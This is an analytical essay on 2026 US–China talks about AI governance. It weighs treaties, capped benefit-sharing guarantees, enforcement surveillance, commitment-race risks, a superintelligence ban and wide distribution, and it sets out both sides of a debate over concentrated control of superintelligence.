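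Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and analysts thought the United States wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues, whereas diplomats and science officials led the earlier talks. The analysis describes this as a practical benefit because the trade teams meet regularly, and predicts that the talks will focus on export controls and the governance of AI models.

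After Xi came to Washington in September, both governments published nearly the same two commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government's text still refers to AI.

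Chinese and American officials also described the results differently. Beijing presented the dialogue as a way to make progress on AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation unchanged, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

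They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They still disagreed about global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

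Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. In this respect it is weaker than a narrower understanding from November 2024, which both governments included in their published accounts, that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

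Both countries are tightening control over their technology. The United States further restricted exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. It also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

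These export controls could obstruct a joint laboratory, which would need permission from both governments to move chips and models. Either government could also offer to relax its controls in return for inspections. Officials who learn to track exports of chips and models would have some of the skills a treaty would require.

### Who could sign, and who could leave?

The international agreements that are easiest for an American president to make are also the easiest to abandon. A president can sign an executive agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the limits on missile launchers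 in 1972. American law generally requires one of these two approvals for agreements that significantly limit the country's armed forces or weapons.

Even a treaty might not bind a later president. The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and presidents have ended them without asking the Senate. In 1979, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit in which members of Congress tried to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan after he recognised the government in Beijing. Congress has tried to prevent such withdrawals in one case, with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it in court.

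In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and can end them. The Communist Party controls this committee, so Xi could probably secure ratification far more easily than Trump could. He could withdraw from a treaty just as easily, because no independent legislature or court could stop him. A treaty that took years to get through the Senate might therefore reassure Beijing more than a quick Chinese ratification would reassure Washington.

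Each government also has reasons to doubt the other's word. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong's way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the declaration no longer had any practical significance, and Britain had no way to enforce it.

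### Leaders who expect to win

A leader who expects to win has less reason to accept any of these limits. In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to speed up AI depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If he believes the danger is small and the United States is ahead, then under this model he has little reason to slow down. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more American restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, which gives Beijing a reason to expect its position to improve.

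How long each leader stays in office could add to the difficulty. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, Trump would still be in office to claim a victory. A concession would hurt him politically at once, while most of the protection gained in return would come under his successors. Xi has no term limit, so he may expect to benefit from a long agreement himself, but he also has more time to wait for better terms.

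Fear of losing control of AI may be easier for both leaders to act on, since a disaster could also hurt the country that wins the AI race. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting a treaty and urged the two governments to share their concerns about this danger. A practical first step would be to agree on what counts as an incident for the new incident channel and how many hours each government has to report one, then test the channel with regular drills. Later, the governments could use it to ask about suspected breaches of an agreement, since a quick answer might prevent a mistaken attack.

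## Could such agreements do harm?

An agreement strong enough to bind the winner of an AI race could also hold people to a bad bargain, exclude other countries, give its enforcers too much power, or make governments' threats more believable. Some of these harms would come from careless drafting, and others from the same features that would make the agreement work.

### Signing before anyone understands the terms

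Forethought's Moorhouse worries that in early deals about AI, many people will sell claims to future resources without considering what they could do with those resources. Such a sale is a mistake however things turn out, unlike a reasonable deal that happens not to pay off, such as insuring a house that never burns down.

His example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. People were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stocks, so most quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario with a similar result, in which some people buy up others' galaxies and the wealth people held before AGI becomes permanent property in space. The sellers might be rich by today's standards, but they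 could hardly earn back what they sold if AI did all the work.

Governments are better informed than most voucher holders were, but they sign on behalf of people who have no say, including those not yet born. Moorhouse replies that waiting can also do harm, because some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. If the parties wait and one side wins everything, it can impose its own untested ideas on everyone. He would allow some early deals, with safeguards.

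| Safeguard | How it limits regret | How it could weaken the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The parties can reconsider when they know more | Each may race for a stronger position before the deal ends |
| Grounds for voiding the deal | A judge or a future AI model can cancel a deal that was unwise when the parties signed it | The winner has a reason to claim that it was unwise |
| Cap, such as 10% of a party's future resources | Nobody can sign away more than that | The loser gets less protection |
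| Test of understanding | People who don't grasp the terms can't sign | Some useful deals never happen |

Grounds for voiding a deal are the riskiest of these, because the winner will nearly always be the one asking to get out. Suppose one in ten agreements was a mistake when the parties signed it, but every winner claims that its own was. A judge who accepts 80% of the valid claims and 10% of the invalid ones would cancel 17% of all agreements, and more than half of those would have been sound. If the judge is a future AI model, the winner may also have built it.

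A cap on how much the winner can promise limits the damage without letting anyone leave the agreement. Moorhouse suggests caps for private deals, but governments could use them too. In his US–China example, if the winner could promise at most 10% of the total, the loser would get 1,000 units, enough to give a cautious government most of the benefit of an equal split.

The parties can also review an agreement without setting an end date. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years. Its terms stay in force until the leading powers agree to change them.

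The danger of deciding too early is a good reason not to sign a detailed, permanent division of the universe now, but a much weaker reason to refuse a capped guarantee, especially one that settles only who owns the resources and lets later generations decide how to use them.

### Two powers and everyone else

Two governments could treat each other fairly while dividing up a world that belongs to other people too. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report on a spring 2026 survey of 362 people, mostly foreign policy experts. Of these, 43% said a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities, and just over half expected a few people in the richest economies to get most of the economic gains. But 84% of those who gave a location were in North America and fewer than 1% were in sub-Saharan Africa, so the survey is weak evidence of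 what people think in the countries most likely to lose out.

Existing proposals give those countries good reason to worry. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are at first the only members of the governing council. They can amend the treaty for everyone, and a country that refuses to join loses access to advanced AI chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown led by the same two powers, offers other countries more. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers with almost no vote, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. But it also calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, and the two powers could stop including them at any time.

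A reader of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that anyone who could carry out a plan for sharing power could also carry out a nearly identical plan that keeps the power for themselves. A Plan A author answers that the plan would put frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries and let the public see how developers train it. Other countries might prefer two dominant powers to one. However, rivals often compete for the support of smaller countries, and a deal between the two powers could end that competition.

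Other countries could ask for a seat, a veto or a guaranteed share. A seat without a veto would give them information and a chance to object in public, but the two powers could outvote them. A veto would protect them better but would make the agreement harder to adapt. If each veto holder independently has a 95% chance of accepting a necessary change, two holders will both accept it 90% of the time, but 20 will all accept it only 36% of the time. Smaller countries could instead share one veto, or hold vetoes only over changes to their own rights.

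The two powers would give up very little by guaranteeing everyone else a share. Suppose that in Forethought's example they took 4,500 units each and left 1,000 for everyone else. A cautious government would still get 97% of the benefit of an equal split. But the two could later agree to take the 1,000 back, and nobody would be strong enough to stop them.

Promises of this kind have a poor record. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* notes that poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually get little of what results, such as products for fighting pandemics. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes a related risk, that most countries will depend on foreign AI but have little influence over how companies develop it.

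Other countries would therefore need something the two powers want. They could host the chips that each power pledges as collateral, and withhold those chips if that power broke its promises to them. They could also build their own AI. According to Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a group of them could probably pool enough computing capacity to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

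Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States led in the 1960s, is a more encouraging precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests it as a possible model for a joint AI project, but leaves membership and voting shares open. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat, and a later agreement limited any member to 40% of the votes. The United States accepted this limit partly because a worldwide network was of little use without other countries in it. A leading power with advanced AI might need other countries less.

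Critics are right that the current drafts exclude other countries. The two powers have little excuse for this, since they would give up little by including a share for everyone else. But other countries should insist on receiving part of that share before the race is over.

### When enforcement concentrates power

Enforcing a balance between two countries could mean monitoring a large part of both economies. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the United States would have grown about nine times as much as China. To prevent this, Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

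Plan A would also give governments physical access to most of the world's AI traffic. The critique of Plan A argues that people will use AI to run companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that can read this traffic can read almost everything. Plan A would let some services keep no record of what users ask, but only on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker form of this protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those limits, the fully private part would be about a millionth of the total.

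Each government could also drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the deal, because its rival cares about finding secret AI projects, not about the privacy of foreign citizens. Plan A argues that surveillance would be worse under all but one of the alternatives it compares, and that the plan would still work with far more private computing. If the plan would still work that way, negotiators should start with the more private version. Inspectors could also use confidential checks that reveal only a pass or a fail, once these are secure enough.

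Scher and colleagues face the same complaint about their treaty, which would track AI researchers' employment and place foreign auditors in some organisations. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear sites, and that narrow powers under joint control would limit abuse. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. If either assumption is wrong, people would live with the extra surveillance and get little protection.

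The enforcement body would need limits of its own. In the draft, its director can tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either the United States or China can veto the change. These limits should stop one power from capturing the body, but they would not stop the two from using it together against a third country or their own critics.

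A single global AI project would increase the potential harm further. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than one country to become authoritarian, because each member will fear the others and demand checks and balances. Those checks could plausibly protect the members from each other, but citizens might be less safe. If the governments agreed to misuse the project, nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist them with.

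The severity of the danger depends on what inspectors examine. A government gains little new power over its own people by counting chips and visiting data centres, but a great deal by reading what they ask their AI. Two states that agree to share only a modest amount of power can tolerate some undetected breaches, and should accept that risk rather than universal monitoring.

### Promises that double as threats

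Any device that makes a promise believable can do the same for a threat. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It would earn criminals more if they could guarantee to restore the files after payment. Governments might likewise use AI-controlled weapons for coercion more often if they could tie the weapons to complicated demands. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares making a threat believable to throwing the steering wheel out of the window while driving straight at another car. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

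Suppose two countries are about to divide 10,000 units equally, but either could set up an AI system that will destroy most of the units unless that country gets 7,000. If only one does this, the other does better to accept 3,000 than to be left with 100. If both do it, each ends up with 100. A government with Forethought's logarithmic preferences would gain from making the threat only if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was below 9%. For a risk-neutral government, the threshold is 41%. Each also has a reason to hurry, because once one country has committed, the other does better to back down. Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race.

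Automatic commitments can also go wrong by accident. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but they recognise that some commitments are believable only because no human can intervene.

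Plan A would let the United States and China disable each other's AI chips, but a country that did so would lose its own chips too. According to the critique, a country could use this power for more than stopping dangerous AI. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and losing the chips would shrink the American one by 40% but the Chinese one by 15%. China's economy would then be about 1.4 times as large as America's, so China could threaten to disable the chips in a dispute over something else. It would also be unclear when to disable them. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous.

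The critique also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, and in one of its scenes the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The Plan A author replies that even this would be better than no deal, and invites better ideas. Under a procedure proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the council can demand more monitoring or call for sanctions.

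The best protection against extortion is to require both sides' consent. Schelling's house buyer could force down the price because he placed his bet without asking the seller. If the host of the collateral accepts it only on terms that both governments have signed, neither can use it to back a new demand. Requiring consent wouldn't stop a country from building a threatening system in secret, but the country could do that without any agreement. The risk of extortion is therefore a strong argument against automatic retaliation and mutual shutdown switches, but a much weaker one against inspections and jointly approved collateral.

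### Would a ban be easier to enforce?

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. Under a ban, there would be no winner who later has to hand over half of everything. A ban would also guard against losing control of AI, which a promise to share the winnings doesn't do. And a government would have nothing to gain by cheating if it believed an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone.

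The ban depends heavily on that belief. A leader who thought the danger was small could see a rival's compliance as a chance to win. Like a power-sharing agreement, a ban would require inspectors to find hidden chips and secret research, and no court could impose it on the United States or China. Under the draft, the whole council must consent to an inspection of a suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore keep its own spies, and a refusal would itself be a warning to the other country.

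A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If it goes on to develop superintelligence, the others may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. That might work against a small country, but using it against a nuclear power would bring back all the dangers of threatening to sabotage a rival's AI.

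A ban would also be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues proposed it in November 2025. They wanted the ban to start before AI could do much of the work of AI research, which it now does at the leading laboratories. After that point, they warned, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which takes more intrusive monitoring.

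The AI Futures Project thinks a very long halt would probably collapse. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's view that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it. The project's *AI 2040* therefore recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, ten years after it would otherwise have arrived in the scenario. *Introducing Plan A* says that the project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Better algorithms could shorten that time.

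A ban only postpones the question of who will hold power afterwards. Governments could combine it with a modest guarantee that takes effect if the ban ends or fails. A country that suspected its rival of cheating would then have less reason to panic.

### Should everyone have it?

Governments and companies could instead spread advanced AI so widely that nobody could dominate. Other people would already have the models, so they would not have to trust a winner to share. They would not be equal, because those with more chips could run more copies. Inspectors would still have to look for secret models better than the public ones.

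*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that sharing AI this widely would be more dangerous than concentrating it. The post supports open models today but predicts that later ones will be able to invent weapons and build still better AI. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year. With two groups at 1% each, the chance would be 2%. Preventing such catastrophes might take universal surveillance, and whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to avoid.

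This argument depends on attackers usually beating defenders, and nobody knows whether they will. The author accepts that encryption and trustworthy AI might let many parties share the job of monitoring. Until someone shows how, it would be safer to spread models that are useful for defence and research but can't design new weapons. That would help ordinary people without settling who controls the strongest systems.

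| Enforcement problem | Power-sharing agreement | Ban on superintelligence | Wide distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | Yes | Yes, perhaps for decades | Yes, if a secret model could be decisive |
| Making a winner hand over a share | Yes | No, while the ban holds | No, once others have the models |
| Making other countries comply | Yes, if they could catch up | Yes | Only to prevent misuse |
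| Stopping misuse by many users | Depends on who gets access | Only for models that already exist | Yes, and this is the main difficulty |

### The case for concentrated control

The post on concentrated power goes further and argues that a single person in secure control of an obedient superintelligence would probably rule well. Its author thinks that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared rivals, wanted wealth or believed false reports. A ruler with a superintelligence would have no rivals, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get honest advice. The author expects decades of safety and reflection to make such a ruler a better person, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99% and of a truly horrible one at 1–10%. The author calls these estimates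 unreliable and would prefer a slowdown or a pause.

One reader replies that people who hurt others whenever they can profit from it are bad, even if they take no pleasure in cruelty. Historical evidence can't settle the argument, because no ruler has been completely secure. But the contest for such power may favour ruthless people, as the author accepts, and the winner might decide to hear only flattery. The author's account of psychology also partly supports power-sharing, because leaders who know their own share is safe have less to fear from each other. Even a 1% risk of a horrible outcome is hard to accept under a single ruler, because nobody else could end it.
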